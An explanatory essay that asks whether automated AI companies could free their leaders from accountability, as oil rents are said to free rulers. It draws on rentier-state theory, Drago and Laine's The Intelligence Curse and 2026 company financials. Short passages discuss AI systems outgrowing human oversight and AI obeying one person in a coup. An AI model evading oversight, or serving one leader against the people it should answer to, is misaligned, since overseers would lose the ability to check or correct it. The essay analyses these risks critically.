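# Rentier states and the resource curse as an analogy for automated AI companies

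## What a rentier state is, and how the idea is applied to AI companies

Rentier-state theory is a body of political science about governments that rely on income from oil, gas or minerals. Its central claim is that a ruler who can fund the state with oil money has little need of taxpayers, and so has less reason to listen to them. Scholars of Iran and the Arab oil producers developed the theory in the 1970s and 1980s, and some writers now apply it to companies that build artificial intelligence. They ask whether, if AI earned a company's income without many staff, the company's leaders would answer to fewer people, as oil-funded rulers supposedly do.

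In this sense, a leader answers to people, or is accountable to them, when they can find out what the leader does, demand reasons, and penalize or remove the leader. Elections and shareholder votes are two ways to hold leaders accountable.

### Economic rent

The theory takes its name from a technical sense of the word "rent". Economic rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource, including capital, in its present use. For a commodity such as oil, one line of arithmetic gives the amount:

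Rent = (price per unit − cost per unit) × quantity

The World Bank estimates countries' resource rents this way, according to notes on the figures from the statistics website Our World in Data. The method note to FERDI's *Total natural resources rents (% of GDP)* states that the cost must include a normal return on capital. A normal return is the profit investors need to leave their money where it is.

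For example, Saudi Arabia's state-controlled oil company, Aramco, sold its crude for an average of $69.20 a barrel in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Extracting a barrel cost $3.51, and capital spending on fields and wells added $8.00, leaving $57.69. This figure is rough because the two costs are averages over oil and gas together and neither allows for a normal return on capital. If investors wanted another $10 a barrel for that return, the rent would be about $48 a barrel, and a field pumping a million barrels a day at that margin would yield about $17.4 billion of rent a year.

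When the oil price changes, production costs stay roughly the same, so most of the change goes into rent. Brent crude, the international benchmark, settled at $59.96 on 7 January 2026 and at $118.35 on 31 March, according to Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 2.07% to Settle at $96.57* (2026). In the second quarter, the US-Iran war had cut the oil producer Aramco's output by about 25% from a year earlier, but Argus Media's *Aramco profit up, export capacity unmoved* (2026) reports that higher prices helped lift its adjusted profit by $8.2 billion, to $33.39 billion. Such income is a windfall because it rises for reasons unrelated to the effort of those who receive it. Rent can also stay steady for decades without any windfall.

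In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Beblawi (1987) cites the economist Alfred Marshall's view that pure rent hardly ever occurs, because nearly all income owes something to past effort and investment. This is true of oil, and even more so of anything a company had to invent before selling it.

### The rentier state

Early in the twentieth century, economists used "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to governments outside Europe. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, traces the present meaning to Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 essay on Iran, which applied the term to states that receive substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. The essay is mostly about Iranian industry. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that its political argument is brief and comes at the end. Mahdavy argues that a government that can grow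 without taxing its citizens is independent of them and has money to spare for buying off pressure groups and coercing dissidents.

Hazem Beblawi, an economist who later became prime minister of Egypt, and the political economist Giacomo Luciani built on that remark in *The Rentier State*, a 1987 collection that IAI (1987), the Italian institute for international affairs, helped to publish. Luciani's chapter separated "production" states, which tax what their people make, from "allocation" states, which mainly hand out what they receive. Beblawi's chapter gave the definition that most later work uses. It has four parts:

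1. Rents predominate in the economy. Every economy has some rent in it, so this is a matter of judgement.
2. The rent comes from abroad.
3. Few people take part in generating it, and the majority only distribute it or use it.
4. The government is its principal recipient.

A rentier state draws a large part of its revenue from rents, usually from abroad, rather than from taxing its own people.

Beblawi thought it crucial that the money come from abroad. When one citizen pays rent to another, the payment transfers wealth that someone in the country had to produce first. Foreign payments can sustain a country that produces hardly anything itself.

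Beblawi put equal weight on how few people produce the income. In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, by his figures, no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force worked in producing and distributing oil wealth, which made up 60 to 80 per cent of GDP. Oil supplied over 90 per cent of government revenue. A country that lives on foreign tourism would not count as a rentier state if most of its people work at serving the tourists, even though its beaches are a gift of nature and its customers are foreigners. Where a few people control the income, Beblawi argued, the same people tend to hold political power. Either they use their economic power to take over the state, or the people who already run the state take over the income.

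Everyone else in a rentier state receives a share of the income. In the early 1950s, the ruler of Kuwait wanted to give the leading families a stake in the new state, so his government bought land from them at prices largely unrelated to its market value. Public employment serves a similar purpose in Iraq today. *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy* (Daoud, 2026) reports that oil provides about 90 per cent of the Iraqi state's income, and that the government employs around 40 per cent of the workforce and pays about twice what private employers do. Daoud regards those salaries as a blunt way of sharing out oil money, with little productive work in return.

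The definition covers more than oil. Ross observes that it includes many exporters of other minerals but excludes exporters of crops, because farming employs far more people per dollar of exports and most of the proceeds go to private hands. Daoud extends it to Suez Canal tolls, foreign aid and the returns on sovereign wealth funds, the state investment funds in which Gulf governments keep their savings. A fund that holds shares overseas brings in foreign money, needs few workers and pays the government, so it meets the same criteria as an oil field. If a portfolio of shares can count, it is reasonable to ask whether a data centre could too.

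### Two claims called the resource curse

The phrase "resource curse" came later, first appearing in print in 1993 according to *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013). People use it for two distinct claims.

The economic claim is that countries rich in natural resources grow more slowly. It became well known mainly through a 1995 paper by the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner, who found that countries more dependent on resource exports in 1970 had lower growth over the following two decades. Similarly, Malik (2017), in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse*, describes reliance on rents as the "original sin" behind underdevelopment in the Arab world.

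The political resource curse is the claim that oil or mineral income makes governments less democratic or less accountable. Ross complained in 2001 that scholars often confused it with the economic resource curse, and they still do, partly because the founding texts argued for both. But one can hold without the other, since a ruler can provide for citizens without being accountable to them. Beblawi described public services in the Gulf as usually adequate and sometimes excellent, at little or no cost to the user, in the same pages in which he described citizens who made few political demands.

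Only the political claim is relevant to the leaders of AI companies. Evidence that oil states grow slowly doesn't help us tell whether a chief executive with a new source of income can ignore the board. A booming AI company wouldn't be a counterexample either, because the worry is about who can restrain its leaders, and if anything that worry is greater when the company does well.

Smith and Waldner show that the political claim also has more than one version. Some scholars mean that oil makes a government less democratic than it was, while others mean that oil helps an existing autocracy last, whatever brought it about. For a company, the first version would mean that a board with real power loses it, and the second that a founder who already controls most of the votes becomes even harder to remove. Scholars have long disputed how well the statistics on oil and democracy support either version.

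### The fiscal bargain

The political claim draws on an older account of taxation. A ruler needs money, traditionally for a war. The people who have the money can hide it, pay late or revolt, and taking it by force is slow and expensive. So the ruler offers them something in return, such as a say in how the state spends the money or better protection for their property. This exchange is called the fiscal bargain.

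England is the standard example. According to *Building Leviathan* (2002), the barons who paid for the Crown's wars demanded a greater voice in running the country and firmer property rights, and had both by 1688. The economic historians Douglass North and Robert Thomas thought the key was "the inability of the Crown successfully to enlarge fiscal revenues" by other means. Less than a century later, the American colonists went to war with Britain partly over taxation without representation.

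Oil income takes away a ruler's reason to offer representation in return for taxes. In what Ross calls the taxation effect, a government with enough oil revenue taxes its people lightly or not at all, and they are less likely to demand accountability from it. Several writers of the 1980s reversed the American slogan to sum up the oil states as "no representation without taxation". Daoud reports that Gulf governments collect less than 5 per cent of GDP in tax, compared with about 25 per cent in advanced economies. Ross also describes a spending effect, in which the ruler uses oil money for patronage that weakens demands for change. Kuwait's land purchases are a good example.

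Jill Crystal's study of Kuwait and Qatar, which Ross cites, found that the discovery of oil made both governments less accountable to the merchants, the traditional commercial class. This may be a closer precedent for a company than governments becoming less accountable to citizens at large, because a company leader also deals with a few distinct groups that each supply something.

What each of those groups can demand depends on how much the leader would lose if it withdrew its work, money or custom. This dependence gives people something to bargain with, but it doesn't ensure that they get accountability in return. John Waterbury, a political scientist of the Middle East whom Ross quotes, doubted that people in the region had got it. Heavy taxation there had provoked revolts, above all in the countryside, but he saw little sign that it had ever turned into pressure for democracy. If Waterbury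 is right, the rulers of the Gulf had no bargain with their people to escape from when the oil money came. Similarly, one has to know who was holding a company's leaders to account before asking what they would be free of.

### From rulers to company leaders

An automated AI company is an AI developer in which AI systems do most of the research, engineering and administration. A company that still needs thousands of engineers to improve its product does not meet this definition, however large its sales. The company's leaders are the few people who decide what it does, such as a chief executive, founder or controlling shareholder.

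Suppose an AI company earns $20 billion a year, and a walkout by its researchers would cost it $8 billion of that. The researchers can ask for a lot, both in pay and in influence over what the company builds and for whom. Now suppose AI systems take over most of the research, so that the same walkout would cost only $200 million. The company still earns $20 billion a year, but its leaders depend on the researchers only a fortieth as much.

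Put side by side, the roles in the two settings match up like this:

| Role | Oil state | Automated AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Ruler | Company leader |
| Source of the income | Oil | AI systems |
| Whose contribution the leader can now do without | Taxpayers | Staff, investors or customers, depending on the version |
| What protects the leader from challenge | Army and police | Open question |

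The top half of the table is easy to accept for the sake of argument. The row for taxpayers is harder, because no group in a company does quite what taxpayers do. Staff resemble taxpayers in being numerous, close at hand and able to refuse, but they supply work, and the company pays them for it. Investors supply money, but a company that earns enough to fund itself may stop needing more from them. Customers also supply money, and the company still depends on them after automation, because without them it would have no income to make it independent of anyone else. Their nearest match in an oil state may be the foreign buyers of the oil, who fund the state but have no vote in it. On that reading, the company's income meets Beblawi's requirement that it come from abroad, in the sense that it comes from outside the organisation.

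How well the analogy holds depends on whether a company's staff or its customers stand in for taxpayers. If staff do, automation weakens them directly and the analogy partly holds. If customers do, automation by itself changes little, and a company that competes with other sellers for many buyers may depend on them as much as before.

The last row is open because force has a separate role in the theory. Besides the loss of taxpayers' leverage, Ross describes a "repression effect", in which resource wealth lets a government spend more on internal security and so hold off demands for democracy. A company leader may have special voting shares or a friendly board, but these are legal arrangements that a court can enforce or set aside. Writers disagree about whether AI systems could ever give a company leader some equivalent of a loyal army.

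Beblawi's remaining condition, that the government is the principal recipient of the rent, also needs some adjustment for companies. Oil money in a rentier state goes to the treasury, and in some of these states the treasury is barely separate from the ruling family's wealth. A company's income belongs to the company, and its shareholders have a claim on what is left after costs. Its leaders control the money but may not own much of it.

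### Governments living on AI taxes, and leaders living on AI income

Writers use this analogy to make two different arguments. In one, the government is the rentier. If machines did most of the work, wages would bring in less tax, governments would come to live on taxes from AI companies, and citizens would lose their hold on power. In the other, the company's leaders are the rentiers, and the people the company used to rely on would lose their hold on power. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make both arguments within a few paragraphs of each other in The Intelligence Curse, an online essay on AI and economic power, where states turn to corporate tax and the AI labs become "the new rentiers".

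Either situation could exist without the other. Saudi Arabia is a textbook rentier state, but the leaders of its oil company have little independence, because the government owns 81.48 per cent of Aramco and sets the country's maximum level of crude production at its own discretion. A government could depend on revenue from AI companies in the same way and keep tight control over their leaders. Equally, the leaders of an AI company could stop needing many staff in a country where most people still have jobs and pay income tax, and the fiscal bargain between citizens and government would not change.

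The second argument covers whether company leaders would answer to fewer people. Government revenue matters here because the government is one of the bodies they answer to. A finance ministry that gets a large share of its money from two or three AI companies may hesitate to fine them or break them up. That dependence may instead motivate the government to take control of them, as the Saudi state did.

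### Four positions

Drago and Laine, among others, expect AI income to free those who control it from the people they now depend on, starting with their employees. Some critics reply that AI income is not a rent, because competition and high costs will keep company leaders working for their customers' and investors' money. Others doubt that company leaders are comparable to rulers even if the income is a rent, because they have no army, police or courts and live under a state that does. A fourth view is that the outcome depends on the rules in force before the money arrives, in companies as in countries.

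## The case that AI income would free company leaders from those they depend on

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies treat people well because people earn them money. A government builds schools because educated people pay more tax, and a company pays good salaries because capable staff bring in more revenue. If AI systems earned the money instead, neither would have the same reason to spend on people or to care what they want.

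### Why companies look after their staff

The Intelligence Curse adds fear as a second motive and does not assume that rulers are kind. People can vote a government out or rise up against it, so even rulers who collect no taxes from them may try to keep them content.

For companies, the main example is Silicon Valley. Technology companies need software engineers' skills and compete to hire them, so they offer high salaries and stock options, along with pool tables, free meals at any hour and a laundry service. The laundry service might keep an unhappy engineer from leaving for a competitor, and the engineer is worth far more to the company than the service costs. According to a footnote, this was true at least until AI got better at programming.

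The laundry service example shows that companies give valuable staff what they want, but not that staff hold leaders to account. Perks don't help staff find out what the chief executive is planning or stop it. To do that, staff have to use the same bargaining power to get a say in what the company does. Technology workers sometimes try, as when they protest against military uses of their work. Leaders who fear losing these workers have a reason to listen, but they would have much less reason if they could replace them all within a week.

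### How a company could come to need few people

Drago and Laine expect AI to replace a company's staff from the most junior upward, a process they call "pyramid replacement". They imagine a chief executive in 2030 who can buy an AI system that finishes any task 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better than the junior staff. The system does one employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the company paid before. Competitors will buy the system too, and a company that keeps paying people for the same work will fall behind, so even a chief executive who likes the junior staff and doesn't want more power over anyone will be under pressure to replace them.

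In Drago and Laine's scenario, the company first hires fewer graduates, then stops hiring them, and lays off its remaining junior staff after a recession or a bad quarter. Better AI systems take over the work of middle managers and then senior ones, until only the top executives remain, directing many AI agents. In the last stage, which Drago and Laine label their most speculative, the boards of some companies find that AI systems make better decisions than the executives and remove the executives as well. Regulation, unions, sceptical investors and work that depends on personal relationships could all slow the process.

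In the final stage of pyramid replacement, software can replace the chief executive too, which complicates the idea that automation frees company leaders. A board that can make this replacement still holds the executive to account, and has more power over them than before, because good chief executives used to be hard to replace. Automation makes the board less dependent on the executive, just as it makes the executive less dependent on the engineers. The leaders who stand to gain are those a board can't remove, such as a founder with most of the votes.

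### The "new rentiers"

An AI company that could automate most work could sell to nearly every other organisation. The Intelligence Curse predicts that AI labs would then become "the new rentiers", drawing income from all economic activity by selling AI to companies and governments that want to replace their workers. It predicts that the labs would also try to move into their customers' industries. As evidence of intent, it cites OpenAI, which in early 2025 was restructuring to remove limits on how much profit it could keep from artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). Critics dispute whether such income would be a rent.

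Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil. An oil state still needs people to run the wells, staff the ministries and serve in the army, but AI and robots could eventually do all of that. AI also keeps improving, so leaders would need fewer and fewer people. And oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other kinds of business and the people who work in them. A leader who lived on AI income would lack that reason, because the income would not run out. Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 plan is an attempt to prepare for the end of oil income, and Drago and Laine are not surprised that the kingdom has tried to reform its treatment of women at the same time.

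The point that AI won't run out applies more to AI in general than to any one company. The technology will still be there in fifty years, but a company's customers could leave for a competitor's model next month, which is a problem an oil field doesn't have.

Drago and Laine argue that if most people had no wages, companies and governments would still trade with one another in land, energy, computing power and robots, and that much of the economy could eventually run without ordinary consumers. The leader of an AI company would then lose millions of small customers and keep a few very large ones, any of which could seriously damage the company by leaving. As the oil comparison suggests, the leader would answer to fewer people, but might have to listen to them more carefully than before.

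### What people supply besides money

Oil money frees a ruler from taxpayers but not from soldiers and officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats tax as only one of the things governments need from people. In their account, people influence a government partly through explicit means such as voting, and partly because it can't function without them. Officials, for example, use their own judgement when they apply the law, and soldiers can refuse an order.

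The government of a rentier state no longer needs its people's taxes, but its ruler still uses oil money to keep the army and the social elite loyal. AI could go further by supplying the revenue, the soldiers and the officials together. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) similarly argues that even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society, and that AI systems that obeyed one person would remove this constraint.

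A company's staff resemble those soldiers and officials more than they resemble taxpayers, because they do the work and can refuse to do it. They also see what the company is doing, which outsiders often can't. An engineer who thinks a product is dangerous can object, tell a journalist or quit. A company that lost its staff would therefore lose much of the information that accountability requires, and the people who could act on it. Some employers already struggle to recruit because people disapprove of what they do. Kulveit and colleagues point out that socially harmful industries could easily hire capable AI workers instead.

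Sharing out the money wouldn't make leaders depend on people again. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a government taxed AI companies and used the proceeds to support everyone else, people would come to depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Similarly, former employees on a generous pension from an AI company would be comfortable but would have no labor to withhold from it.

Kulveit and colleagues think AI work may become too fast and complicated for anyone to oversee, in which case much of the power would pass to the AI systems rather than to company leaders. A leader who no longer needs engineers may also have nobody left who can tell whether the systems are following instructions.

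Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, emphasises that people can withhold their labour. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, she described labour as a valuable thing that nobody can seize. A government can lock workers up, but it can't take their labour and use it. Her article for 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. The leaders of such large projects have to convince their staff that the work is good, or at least acceptable. With an AI workforce they wouldn't have to, and as AI replaced more of the staff, a very small number of people could end up with enormous power.

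Hadshar tentatively applies the oil comparison, mainly to governments. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in democratic Norway and about 70 per cent in the Gulf states, so the size of the share may matter as well as the strength of a country's institutions. If nearly all revenue came from AI, she isn't confident that even good institutions would hold. Her profile also gives reasons why power might stay widely spread. For example, competition could give many actors equally good AI, or regulators' usual response might be enough.

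Her interviewer objected that retired and unemployed people keep their votes although they produce little. Hadshar agreed that people's values affect who gets political power, but she wanted some protection besides other people's good intentions. The objection is weaker when applied to a company. Citizens don't need a job to vote, but most employees have no vote in their company, and they lose any informal influence when they lose their jobs. Shareholders are in a firmer position because their votes come with their shares, whether or not the company still needs their money.

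### Economists who reach a similar point without oil

Some economists expect AI to put fewer people in charge for reasons that have little to do with rent. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic. People he calls "networkers" could work from home, receiving information and sending decisions and advice over the internet, while "caretakers" had to be physically present. Networkers held many of the well-paid jobs in running large organisations, and AI could in principle learn these jobs because their inputs and outputs are all digital.

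In the twentieth century, motors replaced muscle and electric communication made human judgement useful over longer distances, which created a great many jobs in administration. Myerson, a Nobel laureate in economics, thinks the large, literate middle class this produced may have helped democracy to spread. He suggests that AI could reverse the trend by making administration cheaper, producing larger organisations "directed by a smaller number of people". He calls all current predictions of this kind informed speculation.

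Myerson also mentions that firms have an extra reason to spend money on AI, because employees can use the skills a firm teaches them to demand higher pay, while AI systems don't. If he is right, some leaders would automate partly to depend less on their staff. Rulers of oil states didn't have that choice, because they couldn't decide whether their country had oil.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask when a headquarters should take control from local managers. They begin with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that nobody could plan an economy from the centre because the people on the spot have the necessary knowledge. A café manager learns what the neighbourhood likes to eat and can't easily write it all down. If she also owns the ovens, she can fall back on them in a dispute with the chain, so she has good reason to keep learning about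 her customers. In their model, the business produces more when she owns the ovens, as long as her knowledge can't be transferred to others.

AI could change this in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into data that headquarters can store and copy, and it can allow headquarters to process far more of that data at once. Suppose a company has N similar local units, of which headquarters can handle K. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α the fraction of its uncoordinated value that the manager could achieve without headquarters. Once knowledge can move, central ownership is sure to produce more in total if

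λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

For example, with ten units and an α of 0.2, if headquarters can handle only two units, the condition holds only if λ exceeds about 6.2, a very large gain from coordination. If AI lets headquarters handle all ten, λ needs to exceed only about 1.24. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can win even when λ is lower.

The café manager's bargaining power comes from her fallback, which she loses when headquarters has both her knowledge and her ovens. No rent is involved in this case, and headquarters takes over because the company earns more that way.

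As early evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," its co-founder said. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store would stock. Across American retailing, the four largest firms' share rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. This is weak evidence about whether chief executives would gain power over their boards, because most of it predates modern AI and it concerns headquarters gaining power over shops.

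Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for several exceptions. People may keep an advantage over AI in rare cases that leave little data, or where a decision depends on reading someone's face. Even if AI made every decision, some would have to be made locally, because a drone in combat may have milliseconds to react and a rover on Mars would wait minutes for instructions. Competition law and professional licensing can keep control dispersed, and people may prefer a human judge. Local managers may also do better in turbulent times. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to cover a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves. They add that the political effects will depend less on centralisation than on whether anyone can hold the people at the centre to account.

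### Who gets concessions

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, drew on the rise of parliaments in western Europe to model the fiscal bargain between rulers and taxpayers. Taxpayers may get better terms as their assets become more mobile. For instance, a merchant can send his goods to another port, while a landowner can't move his fields.

Bates and Lien conclude that some private-sector groups can gain control over policy in this way, and that groups differ in how easily they can use the market to escape the tax. Rulers concede most to the groups that can withhold revenue, even if other groups are larger or have a better case.

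Skilled engineers are in the merchant's position, because their most valuable asset is what they know and a competitor will pay for it. Automation weakens that position by making their employer need them less. Every competitor that has bought similar AI systems also needs them less, so although they are still free to leave, they have no better job to go to.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not an estimate for any real company.

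Suppose a company has an income of 100. Its staff want an independent body that can inspect the leader's decisions and block some of them. If the leader refuses, there is a one-in-two chance that the staff walk out, which would cost the company 70. Accepting oversight removes the threat but costs the leader 20 per cent of the company's income, in projects that the body blocks. A leader who cares only about these sums will concede if

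chance of a walkout × loss from a walkout > 0.2 × income

The expected loss from refusing is 0.5 × 70 = 35. Oversight costs 20, so the leader concedes.

If automation cuts the loss from a walkout to 10, the expected loss is only 5. That is less than the loss of 20 from conceding, so the leader refuses. The leader's decision changes only once the loss from a walkout falls below 40, so the company could automate much of its work before then without affecting it. The remaining staff might also find it easier to act together. If a few dozen specialists could cause a loss of 30 by leaving, and were 80 per cent likely to do it, the expected loss would be 24 and the leader would still concede.

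Outside rent can free the leader even if staff matter as much as before. Suppose the company starts to receive rent that a walkout wouldn't interrupt, such as licence fees for a finished product. The expected loss from a walkout stays at 35, but oversight now costs 20 per cent of a larger income. With a rent of 75, income is 175 and oversight costs 35, so the leader is indifferent. Above 75, oversight costs more than the expected loss, so the leader refuses oversight. This is closer to what oil is supposed to do for rulers, who could still collect taxes but no longer find them worth the concessions.

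Outside rent can change the leader's decision only if oversight costs a share of income. If it cost a flat 20, no amount of rent would change the leader's mind, because 35 would still be more than 20. Treating the cost as a share is more reasonable when the overseers can redirect spending or claim part of the profits than when they only read the accounts.

Finally, the example adds investors who want the same oversight. The company needs their money for new data centres. If the leader refuses the oversight, there is a one-in-two chance that the investors withhold the money, causing a loss of 60. That adds 30 to the expected loss.

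| Situation | Expected loss if the leader refuses | Cost of oversight | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 35 | 20 | Concede |
| Automation cuts the walkout loss to 10 | 5 | 20 | Refuse |
| Staff matter as before, outside rent of 100 | 35 | 40 | Refuse |
| Automation, and investors can withdraw | 35 | 20 | Concede |
| Outside rent of 100, and investors can withdraw | 65 | 40 | Concede |

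One other group that the leader can't do without is enough to restore the concession. If the leader also depends on investors, and staff matter as much as before, the outside rent would have to exceed 225, rather than 75, before the leader refused. AI income would therefore have to free leaders from everyone with comparable leverage, not just their staff.

But the investors may not want what the staff wanted. An investor who insists on an independent board may be thinking of returns, while the engineers were worried about safety. The leader would then be as accountable as before, but to different people and for different things.

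### Taking control of an automated company

A leader who needs fewer people may be freer but no more secure in the position. A company with thousands of indispensable engineers is hard to seize, because whoever takes the offices still needs the engineers to come to work. If AI systems do the work, whoever controls the company's computers may control the company. A rival executive, a criminal group or a government would then need to threaten or bribe only a handful of people, which is far easier than winning over a workforce.

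Automation would also leave fewer people to notice a leader's misconduct. When dozens of engineers work on each release of a product, a leader who wanted to build in a hidden bias would need many of them to keep quiet. Boards, auditors and regulators already know less about a company than its staff do. If AI systems also wrote the internal reports and public statements, outsiders might learn little that the leader didn't want them to know. A company could reduce these risks by assigning some of its AI systems to audit the leader and report to the board, or by spending part of what it saves through automation on hiring more people to check the work.

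In oil states, Beblawi argued, the same people tend to end up controlling both the income and the state. Automated AI companies could lead to the same result. Since the leader of such a company has no army, the state seems more likely to take over the company than the reverse. A government that wanted the company wouldn't have to persuade its staff to stay. Whoever it put in charge would need as few people as the old leader did, and would also have the state's powers.

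## The case that AI income is not a rent

Drago first posted the argument online, and he and Laine later expanded it into The Intelligence Curse. A reader of the original post objected that AI is the wrong kind of asset for a company to live off. Oil is already in the ground, and its owner knows roughly what it is worth. An AI company has competitors always trying to build a stronger or cheaper model, so it must put everything it has into its next model or fall behind for good. On this view, no company could become a rentier unless it took the lead and then kept everyone else from competing.

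The reader did not think this made the future safer for ordinary people. Companies racing each other might want a poor farmer's land, which a rentier might leave alone.

When another reader doubted that AI would be like a resource at all, Drago answered that he was comparing incentives. AI doesn't have to behave like oil to give powerful people the same reasons to neglect everyone else. A follow-up comment on Drago and Laine's essay series quotes the political scientist Terry Karl, who wrote in 1997 that in oil-exporting countries "economies shape institutions and, in turn, are shaped by them".

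This answer works for staff, because a company that has automated its engineering doesn't need engineers, whether or not it is profitable. The answer works less well for investors and customers, because a company that spends all it earns on keeping up with competitors still needs their money. In the worked example above, investors' ability to withdraw was enough to make the leader accept oversight. So it does matter whether AI companies earn a rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep their capital and other resources in use.

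Several questions in the objection apply to both oil and AI. Is the supply fixed? Is production cheap relative to the price? Does the asset keep its value, can competitors copy it, and do buyers have alternatives?

### Supply and production costs

Geology limits the supply of cheap oil, so a competitor can't build a field as good as Saudi Arabia's. Aramco's extraction and capital costs were also low, at about $11.50 on a barrel that sold for $69.20, or 17 per cent of the price.

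A trained AI model is a computer file that its owner can copy for almost nothing. The scarce part is the computing power to run it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought some of its computing power in the third quarter of 2026 under short-term commitments. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors this "currently costs significantly more" than computing power under its multi-year deals. A shortage of computing power creates a rent for somebody, but an AI company that has to hire computers pays that rent.

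Computing is a large cost even in a good quarter. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $11.6 billion in sales in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or 48 cents per dollar of sales. This was much better than the last quarter of 2025, when computing cost more than Anthropic earned in sales. But the share of sales spent on computing was still almost three times the share of Aramco's oil price that went to extraction and capital spending combined, and Anthropic also had to pay its staff.

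### What the companies earned

Three sets of accounts from late 2026 show how unevenly profits are spread across the AI industry. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sell AI models, and Nvidia designs most of the chips that run them.

| Company | Quarterly revenue | Headline profit or loss | Headline margin | Operating margin, with stock pay as a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion (adjusted operating) | −109% | about −135% |
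| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −$0.57 billion (operating) | −3% | −3% |
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $65.3 billion (net income) | 56% | 67% |

The OpenAI figures come from documents for investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives the revenue, and *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives the loss, which was $10.1 billion in the previous quarter. The Nvidia figures come from *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) and cover a quarter that ended about four weeks after the other two.

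The headline margins measure different things. Nvidia's net income is what remains after tax and all other costs, while OpenAI's adjusted operating loss excludes employee stock pay, which cost another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese news report. The last column makes all three roughly comparable by adding stock pay to OpenAI's loss and using Nvidia's operating income of $77.5 billion, from AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026).

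OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures aren't quite comparable either. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts the full value of what cloud companies sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales. Under Anthropic's method, OpenAI would report higher revenue, and its loss would be a smaller percentage of that revenue.

Anthropic is so close to breaking even that whether it made a profit depends on the measure used. It would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion for the quarter, or 8 per cent of sales, without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. The company's own adjusted measure, which also leaves out stock pay, gives a margin of 15 per cent, down from 19 per cent the quarter before. Its net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1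 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of that to an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, so the loss has little to do with selling AI.

A company can earn a rent and still report an operating loss. A government that spent all its oil money on a new city would still have received the rent. An AI company could likewise be earning a rent from its existing models and spending it on new ones. That depends on whether the spending is optional. If OpenAI could halve its budget for new models and keep its customers, part of today's income would be a rent that its leaders choose to invest. If its customers would leave, the spending is a cost of staying in business.

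### How long a lead lasts

A little arithmetic shows why the answer depends on speed. Suppose a model costs F to build, including a normal return for the investors who paid for it. In its first month it brings in m more than it costs to run. Each month after that, the margin shrinks by a fraction d as competitors catch up. Over its whole life the model earns m + m(1 − d) + m(1 − d)² and so on, which adds up to m/d. Then

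Rent from the model = m/d − F

A hypothetical model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $1 billion in its first month. If the margin shrinks by 5 per cent a month, the model earns $20 billion in all, and $14 billion of that is rent. If it shrinks by 20 per cent a month, the model earns $5 billion and never pays back its cost. The company breaks even at about 17 per cent. The same product can therefore earn a large rent, as an oil field does, or none at all, depending on how quickly competitors match it.

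Economists call income a quasi-rent when it exceeds the cost of running an asset but does no more than repay the cost of creating it. A quasi-rent can look like a rent for a while, but a leader who spent it freely would have no money left to build the next model.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI companies' leads are short-lived. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 per cent between the second and third quarters, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) says the company regained momentum through new models and lower prices. Over the same period, Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 144 per cent to 47 per cent. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) links the slowdown partly to customers disliking several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's new one was impressive. By the end of September, OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion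 a year, compared with $68 billion for Anthropic when its third-quarter revenue is multiplied by four. Part of the gap is due to Anthropic's broader way of counting partners' sales.

Even so, 47 per cent in three months is very fast growth, and Anthropic must have kept most of its customers through the difficult period to achieve it. The number of businesses paying it more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. Customer loyalty is hard to judge in a market growing this fast, because a company can lose market share to a competitor and still sell more than before.

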